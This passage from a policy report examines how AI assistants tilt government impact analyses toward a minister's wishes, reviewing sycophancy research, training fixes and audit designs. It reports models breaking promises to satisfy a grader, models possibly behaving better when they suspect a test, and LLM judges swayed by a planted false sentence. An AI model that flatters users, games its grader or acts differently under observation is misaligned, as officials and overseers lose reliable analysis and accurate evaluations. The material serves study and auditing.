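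Many developers now let an LLM judge score answers instead of people. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write scoring rules for twenty desirable qualities, such as supportiveness and empathy. The rules for "social harmony" rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained a small Llama model with each set of rules, and again with rules that favoured the opposite quality. After 1,000 training steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the rules that emphasised the qualities and 36.9% with the opposite rules. The gap grew steadily during training. But the researchers had picked qualities likely to produce a gap. When they tested twenty random qualities, emphasising some raised inappropriate agreement and emphasising others lowered it.

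Information about the user had a larger effect. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points across fourteen models. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference. The profiles were synthetic and the questions were designed to provoke sycophancy, so the figures do not show how often this happens in ordinary use. Still, a department could easily delete any note in an assistant's memory that an official works for a deregulating minister.

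### Deference that starts before post-training

Better preference data may not fully remove the problem. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, compared thirteen versions of open models, from base models to finished assistants. They added a claim such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and measured how much the claim shifted the model's probabilities.

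Every base model already deferred to such claims, and more to a professor than to an unreliable source. The tendency to give way in conversation arose later, in post-training. When the user objected without offering a reason or another answer, base models mostly kept their answer, but every post-trained version dropped its answer more often than its base model.

A drafter usually reveals a preference in the first request, so tilt is more like deferring to a claim than giving in to an objection. Removing flattery from the preference data might therefore leave much of the tilt in place. This is only an analogy, because a minister's hope that a rule will pass differs from a factual claim, such as one about hospital admissions.

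### Learning what the grader wants

An assistant in training can also learn to aim for whatever it expects the grader (the automated process that scores its answers) to reward. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a training run that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task and the company's leaders prefer honesty. In the other's, the two preferences are swapped.

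The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late version's honesty depended much more on what it had learned about the grader than the earlier version's did.

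This result suggests that rewarding balanced analyses may teach a model to produce what a grader recognises as balance, and that the model may do so less reliably when it does not expect grading. It is not evidence of tilt towards a drafter, since these models often favoured the grader over users.

### Editing the reward model

If a reward model favours agreement, developers could try to remove that bias before training the assistant. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tried this on five reward models. While a reward model reads an answer, it represents the text internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over answers that had a feature, such as a hedge, and over matched answers that lacked it. The difference between the averages gives a direction p, scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from each list h:

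h′ = h − (p · h)p.

Editing the reward models reduced biases related to an answer's length, position in a list and expressions of uncertainty, while average accuracy on a general test of reward models fell by less than one point. Before the edit, adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. An assistant trained with such a model could learn to leave out the doubts that an honest policy impact analysis should state.

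The edit did not solve sycophancy. On questions the reward models could otherwise answer, they preferred a wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time when the user had suggested it. Fein and colleagues could not reduce this without also reducing agreement with correct suggestions or causing other problems. They conclude that the models' internal signals for agreement and quality overlap. More complicated edits might separate the two.

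### Changing the request or the model's internal state

Anyone who uses an assistant can change the request without retraining the model, most obviously by adding "Do not be sycophantic". Bhalla and Gligorić tested this instruction on contested yes-or-no questions and found that it made some models less sycophantic but Llama 4 Scout more so. It worked least well when the user sounded certain, which is when models were most sycophantic.

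Their alternative has the model imagine the opposite request. Ten worked examples show it how to identify what the user's wording suggests, consider the answer if the wording had suggested the opposite, reason from general knowledge, answer without the user's assumption, and then decide. For moderately certain wording, Llama's sycophancy score fell from 0.97 to 0.07. Before the change, Llama was about nine times as likely to give an answer when the user favoured it as when the user opposed it. Afterwards, it was about 1.2 times as likely.

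The method reduced sycophancy to near zero in most of the six models, but it made Claude Haiku 4.5 even more inclined to disagree with confident users. With the method applied, Haiku gave a given answer only about 0.4 times as often when a user confidently favoured it as when a user confidently opposed it. Bhalla and Gligorić also found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to explicit evidence under this method.

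An official could adapt the method by asking the assistant to draft the findings as if the minister wanted the opposite result, compare the two drafts, and explain every difference. The trial covered only one-word verdicts, so nobody knows whether this would recover a study missing from the original draft.

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, tried to keep a model's decisions stable by changing its internal state as it reads the request. They gave three small open models two-option decisions about moral dilemmas, medical triage, court cases and conflicting duties, then retold each case with the same facts but a different emphasis, for example on short-term consequences. Their method, VALIGN, prompts the model to step back and rely on its core values. It also shifts the model's internal state towards a direction derived from the model's own description of those values,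 and removes directions associated with vivid or time-related wording.

| Model | Decisions reversed, no remedy | With an instruction to be objective | With VALIGN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.6% | 50.7% | 13.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 21.9% | 52.3% | 18.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 32.3% | 53.1% | 21.1% |

When told to be objective, the models reversed about as many decisions as they would have by tossing a coin each time. Some of the reversals seen when no remedy was applied were ordinary instability, since paraphrasing a case alone also reversed many decisions. None of the cases stated a user's wish, so the trial tested a broader weakness than tilt.

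VALIGN is also awkward for government because it makes decisions steadier by tying them to the model's own values rather than those of elected ministers.

### Training a model to ignore a cue

Consistency training addresses the problem more directly by teaching a model to answer the same way with and without a cue, meaning words that point to an answer without giving evidence for it. In the simplest version, the model first answers a neutral question. Developers then add a cue to the question, such as a user's preference for a wrong answer, and train the model to give its original answer. People don't need to write answers for the training because the model generates them.

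Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, tested consistency training on five models. They measured how often each model avoided a wrong answer that the user had suggested, and checked its general knowledge by asking the same questions without the suggestion.

| Model | Avoided the wrong suggestion, before and after | General knowledge, before and after |
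|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9%, 61.7% | 61.0%, 61.6% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4%, 80.0% | 76.9%, 78.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1%, 74.0% | 65.9%, 66.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8%, 79.5% | 81.4%, 82.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0%, 89.2% | 90.3%, 89.1% |

Gemini gained least, partly because it had less room to improve. When the researchers trained it on answers from the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of fresh ones, its general knowledge score fell to 66.4% and it followed wrong suggestions more often than before.

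Consistency training assumes that the model's answer to a neutral request is good. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes sycophancy as a failure to keep an answer constant when only the user's preference changes. That describes tilt well, but a constant answer can still be wrong. When given a neutral request, Yang's models often missed the harm from vaccination in the invented health records, and consistency training could teach them to miss it whatever the minister wanted. When Africa and Mani applied the training to models that were already sycophantic, the models became more sycophantic.

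### Losing good advice along with bad

Most trials of consistency training used only wrong suggestions, so they could not show what happens when the user is right. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, tested both cases. They trained two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, on the same questions using four versions of the method. All four versions reduced the influence of wrong suggestions, but they reduced the influence of correct ones about as much. The models therefore benefited much less from a user who knew the answer to a question they could not answer alone.

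The training data may explain part of this. The user's suggestion was correct in only 239 of 1,213 training questions (about 20%), no better than guessing among four or five options, so it was reasonable for a model to learn to ignore it. Gupta and colleagues tried to train one version of the method to recognize when a suggestion was right, but this mostly weakened the method's effect on wrong suggestions too.

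The harm to an impact analysis depends on what the assistant learns to ignore. If it ignores an engineer's experience of fitting filters as well as the minister's wishes, it will avoid tilt but produce a worse analysis.

The position of the suggestion also mattered. In training, it always came before the question. When the researchers moved it to the end of the request, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of the tendency to follow wrong suggestions. An assistant that ignored "the minister wants this rule" at the top of a request might therefore respond to the same words at the bottom. Training with suggestions in four positions made one method also work when the suggestion came last, but halved its effect in Llama when the suggestion came first.

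Gupta and colleagues point to a more promising approach by another team, which made the suggestion correct half the time and rewarded the model for right answers whether or not the suggestion was correct. Models trained this way kept their performance when the suggestion was correct. Using this approach for an impact analysis would require knowing the right answer, which is possible with simulated data but rarely with real policies.

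### False balance and what developers ask for

In the 2025 versions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its assistant not to flatter users and to keep the facts the same however a user phrases an objective question. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic also rules out flattery and asks for balanced information on contested political questions, but adds that this does not excuse false balance. An assistant that followed either document would give opposed ministers the same estimates. Both documents describe intended behaviour, so a department still needs to test how the models actually behave.

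Tests of political writing show that balance is difficult. In *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked models to argue for and against paired subjects, such as socialism and capitalism. One LLM-judged score measured whether the model's rhetoric treated the two sides alike, and another measured how substantively the model helped. GPT-5.5 scored 38% for even treatment and 76% for helpfulness, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 41% and 73%.

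The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, to be both more even-handed and more helpful. According to them, rewarding balance alone pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and "both sides" answers, while rewarding helpfulness alone teaches it to adopt whatever position the user requests. They therefore mixed two kinds of training request. On requests that tested balance, they multiplied the reward for balance by a reward for helpfulness, so a balanced but unhelpful answer earned no reward. With about 500 requests of each kind, Qwen's score rose from 21% to 62% for even treatment and from 52% to 95% for helpfulness, above every leading model they tested. They used Gemini as the judge in training and GPT-5.5 in the final test, which makes it less likely that Qwen had only learned to score well with one judge.

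The reward for balance was highest for answers midway between a left-leaning and a right-leaning one. That target is reasonable for rhetoric about socialism but poor for facts, because an assistant trained towards the middle could tilt every analysis against whichever side had the better evidence.

Irpan and colleagues warn that consistency training might teach a model to ignore more than it should. If developers trained an assistant to ignore every mention of a minister's wishes, it might disregard a lawful instruction to use a 7% discount rate, or refuse to write an openly one-sided speech. Training examples would have to include requests where the minister's wishes should change the answer as well as requests where they should not.

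### A proposal for training on impact analyses

Developers could combine these ideas in training data for policy drafting, as proposed below. The political training by Phan and colleagues is the nearest precedent, but they compared rhetoric about different subjects, not findings from the same evidence.

Each training case would start with one evidence file. For the filter rule, it might contain simulated hospital records with a known effect, cost data, and short studies of varying quality. Experts would list twenty findings that a complete analysis should report, including the counterevidence. The assistant would then write the analysis twice, once for a minister who has promised to introduce the rule and once for a minister who has promised to scrap it. A simple reward for the pair would be

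R = A × C × (1 − D).

A is 1 if the estimates and verdicts in both drafts fit the known answer, and 0 otherwise. C is the average share of the twenty findings that the drafts include. D is the share of findings that appear in only one of the two drafts.

| Pair of drafts, both with correct estimates and verdicts | C | D | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both include the same 18 findings | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 |
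| Each includes 18, but they leave out different ones | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.72 |
| Both include the same 10 findings | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Multiplying the terms prevents some ways of gaming the score. Two identical drafts score low if they say almost nothing and zero if they repeat the same wrong estimate. The evidence should clearly favour the rule in some files, clearly count against it in others and be mixed in the rest, so that an assistant cannot score well by always calling the evidence mixed.

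The assistant would also need training cases that show when its answer should change. The correct estimate changes if the engineer supplies measurements missing from the file, and the correct totals change if the department lawfully sets the discount rate. If the minister asks for a speech, the assistant may argue for one side using accurate figures. Developers should vary where and how each request reveals the preference, and test the assistant on policies and wordings that it did not see in training.

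Expert checklists would be expensive, and a model could learn to satisfy the checklist while tilting whatever the checklist omits, such as tone. Training on finished drafts may also do little for agents that analyse data over many rounds, because a slant can build up as they react to results, as happened in Miao and colleagues' experiment. Rewarding such agents would require comparing every specification they ran for each minister, including those they did not report.

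## How an assistant can be audited for tilt

A department usually can't retrain the assistant it buys, but it can test the assistant before officials rely on it. The paired drafts in the training proposal above would also work as an audit. The audit should add a third draft, written from a request that expresses no preference.

### One evidence file, three briefs

The auditor can use the evidence file from that proposal, with a checklist of ten favourable and ten unfavourable findings that the assistant doesn't see. The three briefs differ in a single sentence. The approval brief says that the minister has promised to bring in the rule, the rejection brief says that the minister has promised to scrap it, and both mention an announcement in March. The neutral brief says only that the minister will announce a decision in March, so any difference between the drafts comes from the wish and not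 from the mention of a minister. Each run needs a new session, with the same model version, standing instructions and search tools that the department's staff use. The auditor then scores four things:

1. **Net benefit.** A script copies the benefits minus the costs, at 3% and at 7%, from each draft.
2. **Verdict.** Two people who don't know which brief produced the draft mark whether it favours the rule.
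3. **Counterevidence.** They count how many favourable and how many unfavourable findings from the checklist the draft includes.
4. **Tone.** They rate the wording on a fixed scale, after someone else has deleted any sentence that gives the brief away.

The auditor should write down in advance how many runs to do, which comparison will count, and how large a difference would disqualify the assistant. Otherwise the auditor could search the scores for a convenient result, just as an agent can search specifications for one.

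### An invented result

Suppose the auditor runs each brief 40 times and gets these results:

| | Approval brief | Neutral brief | Rejection brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts that favour the rule | 26 of 40 | 22 of 40 | 14 of 40 |
| Average net benefit at 3% | $19m | $19m | $19m |
| Favourable findings included, out of 10 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 6.0 |
| Unfavourable findings included, out of 10 | 6.2 | 7.7 | 8.0 |

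The rule wins 65% of drafts under the approval brief and 35% under the rejection brief, a difference of 30 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is

√(0.65 × 0.35 / 40 + 0.35 × 0.65 / 40) ≈ 0.107,

or 10.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 9 to 51 points.

If the briefs made no difference, a gap this large would appear in fewer than one audit in a hundred. Only the minister's wish differed between the briefs, so the auditor can conclude that the wish changed the verdicts. In the scores, the verdicts and the selection of findings changed but the net benefit stayed at $19m, so a reviewer who rechecked the arithmetic would have found nothing wrong.

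The size of the tilt is much less certain. A 9-point difference would affect about one draft in eleven, and a 51-point difference about half of them. The audit also doesn't show whether the approval brief or the rejection brief had the larger effect, because their differences from the neutral brief (10 and 20 points) each have a margin of about 21. It doesn't show which verdict is right, or what the assistant would do with a different rule, different wording or a later model.

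A small audit is even weaker as evidence that an assistant is safe. If 20 of 40 drafts had favoured the rule under each brief, the measured difference would have been zero, but the interval would still have stretched 22 points either way. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points, the auditor would need about 390 runs per brief. Each agent's analysis cost $1.68 in the immigration experiment by Miao and colleagues. At that price, running all three briefs would cost about $2,000, probably less than paying people to score the drafts.

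An auditor learns more from extra evidence files than from extra runs on one file. Two hundred runs per brief on the filter rule would measure tilt precisely for that rule, but ten runs per brief on each of twenty files would give some evidence about the next rule the department writes. Some files should contain simulated data with a known answer, so that the auditor can also catch errors that appear under every brief. The files should include both close and clear decisions, because an audit of only close cases would exaggerate how often tilt changes a verdict, and an audit of only clear cases could miss the tilt.

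### How unusual a reported figure is

A three-brief audit tests an assistant in general. A minister with a finished analysis wants to know whether someone picked its headline figure from many possible ones. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value for this purpose (the m stands for "multiverse"). It is the chance that a reasonable analysis of the same data, picked at random, would give a result at least as extreme as the reported one. A p-value, by contrast, keeps the analysis fixed and imagines drawing new data. If t is the reported result and T is the result of the randomly picked analysis, then

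m = 2 × the smaller of Pr(T ≤ t) and Pr(T ≥ t).

The doubling accounts for results that are unusually high or unusually low. Suppose the department reports a net benefit of $40m for the filter rule, and only two of the 96 specifications from the earlier example give that much or more. If all 96 are equally likely, m is 2 × 2/96, or about 0.04. The $40m may be defensible, but the minister has a reason to ask why the department chose that specification.

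Human analysts rarely record every specification they try, so until recently the m-value was hard to calculate. Miao and colleagues estimate it with a method called Agentic Bootstrap, which collects every specification logged by agents with opposing beliefs, as in their immigration experiment, and by agents with no stated belief. Other agents repair or discard the faulty specifications, and the method then calculates the m-value from the reported result's position among those that remain.

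For the immigration question, the comparison set came from 60 runs and cost about $100. The middle 95% of its specifications had Z-statistics between −5.3 and 2.9, a range that includes both a strongly significant fall in support for welfare and a significant rise. In effect size, this range was 2.8 times as wide as the average analysis's confidence interval, so a reader who saw only one analysis and its margin of error would have greatly underestimated the uncertainty.

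Miao and colleagues placed 897 specifications from 42 human teams within this range. If the teams had picked reasonable analyses at random, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05 and 1% below 0.01. The actual shares were 13.5% and 1.8%. Of the statistically significant human results, 40% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents' significant results. Miao and colleagues also rebuilt the comparison set with a different agent and model, and 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold stayed the same.

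They consider the excess consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. Another possible explanation is that the agents' specifications had gone through repair and review, while the human ones had not gone through the same process. An analyst who underestimates the standard error gets an extreme Z-statistic without selecting results. About a fifth of the human specifications also used types of statistical model that the agents never produced. A low m-value is a good reason to question an analysis, but it doesn't prove that the analyst searched for the result.

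### Who decides which analyses are reasonable

As Miao and colleagues acknowledge, the m-value always depends on a set of analyses that someone has declared reasonable. A department that wanted to leave lost working days out of the filter analysis could add a thousand specifications that omit them, and the omission would then look typical. Miao and colleagues' own set has a milder version of this problem. Two thirds of the runs came from agents with opposing beliefs, which tended to explore specifications that suited those beliefs. Including these runs covers analyses that a neutral agent might never try, but it may also make a slanted report look less unusual.

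Experts don't provide a clear standard either. Doctoral-level reviewers checked the immigration analyses and analyses of three other questions, and they agreed with one another only modestly (0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement). Bertran and colleagues also say that any definition of a reasonable analysis depends on the standards chosen.

An office other than the one proposing the rule should therefore choose the set before anyone sees the results. In the United States, the White House office that reviews significant rules could do this. It should leave out choices that the law or official guidance has already made. For example, it would calculate one m-value at a 3% discount rate and another at 7%, because agencies have to report both. Where economists disagree, as they do about baselines, it could publish an m-value for each position.

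Even a well-chosen set of analyses measures only how typical a result is. In Yang's invented health records, models often adjusted for medication use, which hid part of the harm. If most analyses in the set made that mistake, the correct estimate would have a low m-value.

### Safeguards for a single analysis

The easiest safeguard is a decision rule that the department fixes before it sees any estimates, such as "the rule passes if net benefits are positive at both discount rates". If someone checks that the conclusion follows the decision rule, a strict one could prevent the kind of reversal that Alizadeh and colleagues saw in Claude Code's verdicts, but it does not guard against a slanted estimate.

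A department can also report the results of many specifications together, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. Bertran and colleagues want one to accompany every AI-generated analysis. They also suggest testing a finished document by giving its written method to many agents, letting them fill in whatever it leaves open, and measuring how far their results spread. If the filter rule's net benefit varied widely depending on how the agents treated two towns with odd records, the published analysis should have explained its choice about those towns. But somebody still has to choose which specifications to include, and if they all omit lost working days, the consistency of their results would be falsely reassuring.

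Publishing the prompts, which Bertran and colleagues also recommend, would expose a request that began "I want to show". To be useful, the record would also need to include the assistant's standing instructions, whatever it remembers about the user, the attached files and the drafts the official threw away. Even a full record might not show a preference if the assistant had found the minister's promise in a news search. This safeguard is the furthest from current practice, since agencies do not yet say which rules AI helped them write.

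### When the model labels the evidence

Officials also use models to turn text into data. An agency might have a model label 10,000 public comments as for or against the filter rule, then test whether small firms oppose it more often than large ones. The wording of the labelling prompt can determine the result of that test by changing how the model labels the comments.

Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how easily the choice of model and prompt can change a study's conclusions. They repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies with 18 models and several prompts, and used the 13 million resulting labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no true effect, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant effect. Someone choosing among the combinations could also hide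 98.1% of the true effects, and could make 68.3% of them significant in the wrong direction.

These figures show what a determined person could do, not how often it happens. But honest users also ran a high risk of reaching wrong conclusions. When a reasonable model and prompt were picked at random, the conclusion was wrong for about 31% of hypotheses with the best models tested, and for about half with the smallest. Results close to the significance threshold were wrong nearly 70% of the time. Better prompts barely helped. Baumann and colleagues treated conclusions from human labels as correct, so some of these errors may be the humans'. Newer models may also do better.

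In the same study, analyses that used 100 human labels alone had a false-positive rate of about 10%, compared with 30–40% for those that mixed human and model labels without correcting for the model's errors. An agency could therefore have staff label 100 randomly chosen comments and check whether those labels support the conclusion drawn from the model's labels, though such a small sample would miss many real differences.

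Ordinary preregistration offers little protection here. It works because the analyst commits to a plan before the data exist, but an official who already has the comments can try many prompts on them and then register the one that gave the preferred result. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose committing to the prompt, the analysis and a list of eligible model families, then running the analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so that nobody can tune the prompt to that model in advance.

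Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on two tasks in which there was nothing to find. In one, models looked for AI-written text in scientific peer reviews from 2020, before such tools were widely available. In the other, models compared two days of people's food diaries and judged which day had fewer calories. The second day was lower about half the time. Across 20 models and 11 set-ups, a false finding on one model disappeared on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries. They also preregistered their own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven set-ups that had produced a false finding on the previous model, six did not produce one on the next.

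Much of this protection may come from measuring again. In the diary task, a false finding meant that the model chose the second day in at least 53 of 100 pairs. Only about a quarter of results reached that level, so if each result had been unrelated to the one before, about three in four false findings would have disappeared anyway, which is close to what happened. An agency with new comments to label might get similar protection by running a fixed prompt on them with its existing model.

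The median wait for a new model was 10.3 days. That is short compared with most rulemakings, but the US Department of Transportation's general counsel wanted a draft rule ready for White House review in 30 days, and the wait is about a third of that.

| Safeguard | What it makes harder | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Decision rule fixed in advance | Choosing the verdict after seeing the estimates | Slanted estimates and omitted effects |
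| Many specifications reported | Presenting one convenient specification as the only one | Choices that every specification shares |
| Prompts and discarded drafts published | Asking for a conclusion, or keeping the best of twenty drafts | Preferences that the assistant finds elsewhere |
| Preregistration for the next model | Tuning a prompt until the labels suit | A slant that old and new models share |

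### When a model scores the audit

Scoring thousands of drafts by hand is slow, so an auditor may want to use an LLM judge. Some judges are agents that can open files and run code to check the work they are grading. *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, November 2026) found that this ability does not protect them from suggestion.

In one study, four models judged whether other agents had completed tasks such as moving a database or fixing a software fault, and an automatic check provided the right answers. Adding one false sentence to a judge's instructions, which said that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the judge had previously got right. Even an offhand remark from someone who admitted they had only skimmed the work overturned about 10%.

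In 67–75% of the verdicts that the two Claude judges wrongly reversed, the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then overrode it to agree with the expert. These two judges deferred to the expert more often in cases they investigated for longer. On four of the five sets of tasks, it was easier to make judges condemn good work than approve bad work. An audit could therefore produce a false finding of tilt if the judge's instructions mentioned that staff had already complained about the assistant.

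How much a judge's errors matter depends on whether they are related to the brief. If a judge misread one verdict in ten at random, the 30-point difference in the invented audit would shrink to 24 points, because the errors would pull the rates in both groups towards 50%. Now suppose that half of the assistant's drafts favour the rule under either brief, but the judge can see the brief and changes one in ten of the verdicts that conflict with the minister's wish. Measured support would be 55% when the minister wants the rule and 45% when the minister opposes it, a 10-point tilt that doesn't exist.

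Brown and colleagues added an instruction telling the judge to distrust any earlier review and reach its own conclusion. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, the false sentence then overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the false sentence also led the judge to correct only 12% of its wrong verdicts, down from 30%. An auditor can avoid this trade-off by keeping the brief and all earlier opinions from the judge. The auditor should also have people score a random sample of drafts to see how often the judge is wrong.

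### When a model suspects a test

An assistant may also behave better in an audit than in ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on the model reasoning about how it will be graded or rewarded, and cautions that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. In the experiment by Højmark and colleagues, what a model had learned about its grader strongly affected whether it kept a promise. A model that recognises a bias test could produce balanced drafts for the auditor and tilted ones for officials.

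The assistant sees only one brief in each session, so it can't detect the comparison, but an unusually tidy evidence file or an invented department might still indicate a test. A more realistic audit would take real requests from the department's records, change only the words that reveal what the minister wants, and run both versions on the department's own system. The auditor could also repeat some runs with a sentence saying that the task is a test of bias. If the tilt shrank in those runs, the ordinary audit would probably be understating it too. If the tilt didn't change, the assistant might behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it might have detected a test even without the added sentence.

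### What the companies' own tests measure

AI companies already publish tests of political balance. Anthropic gives a model paired prompts on the same political topic, one left-leaning and one right-leaning, and compares the answers. The score partly reflects how well the model engages with opposing perspectives, according to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025). In November 2025, Anthropic gave its own Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 94% for even-handedness, as Fortune (2025) reported. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias or agreed way to measure it. Its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* describes how it built and graded the test, so others can examine its choices.

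In October 2025, OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* put GPT-5's bias 30% below that of its earlier models and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias. That percentage is of little use for judging policy drafting, because it covers every kind of conversation, including many unrelated to politics. The problems OpenAI still found are more relevant. Emotionally charged prompts were more likely to produce bias, and one of the most common forms was uneven coverage of the two sides.

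Neither test would reliably detect tilt. If an assistant wrote equally slanted analyses for two ministers with opposite wishes, it would be treating the left and the right alike, and might lose marks only for neglecting opposing views. A three-brief audit would give the same assistant the worst possible result. All the models in these tests also have newer successors, so a department would need fresh results for the version it plans to use.

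### What government buyers have to ask for

A memorandum from OMB's director, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), requires American agencies' contracts for language models to address two principles from an executive order of July 2025. The first, truth-seeking, requires a model to be truthful when a user asks for facts or analysis, and to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, bars developers from intentionally building partisan judgements into a model's outputs, unless those judgements are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

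That exception covers much of the tilt this audit is meant to detect, because the drafter's request prompts the slant. The neutrality principle therefore restricts a developer who favours one party but does little to restrict an assistant that favours whichever party is asking. The truth-seeking principle is a better basis for a complaint, because an assistant that is asked for analysis and drops counterevidence to please a minister is hardly answering truthfully.

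The memorandum requires agencies to collect little evidence about tilt. They must request the vendor's acceptable use policy, a summary of the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. An agency that wants more assurance may request other items, including the results of bias tests, such as tests with pairs of political prompts. The reporting channel is unlikely to reveal much tilt, since an official who gets the conclusion they hoped for has no obvious reason to complain.

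Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and several have issued their own instructions. The Department of Energy (2026) sent its contracting staff a letter on the two principles in May. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, issued an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October and included some changes industry groups had requested (Robles (2026), in *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*). Companies including Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia had objected to parts of an earlier draft, and its "unbiased AI principles" were among the disputed points (Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). The Pentagon issued guidance on 23 October (Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

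An agency could ask for a three-brief audit under the existing memorandum, which allows requests for further information that bears directly on the principles. The agency could require the vendor to report results for each new model version, and keep its own evidence files secret so that nobody can train a model on them. The memorandum also tells agencies to make the relevant requirements a condition of payment, so that they can end a contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB decides otherwise.
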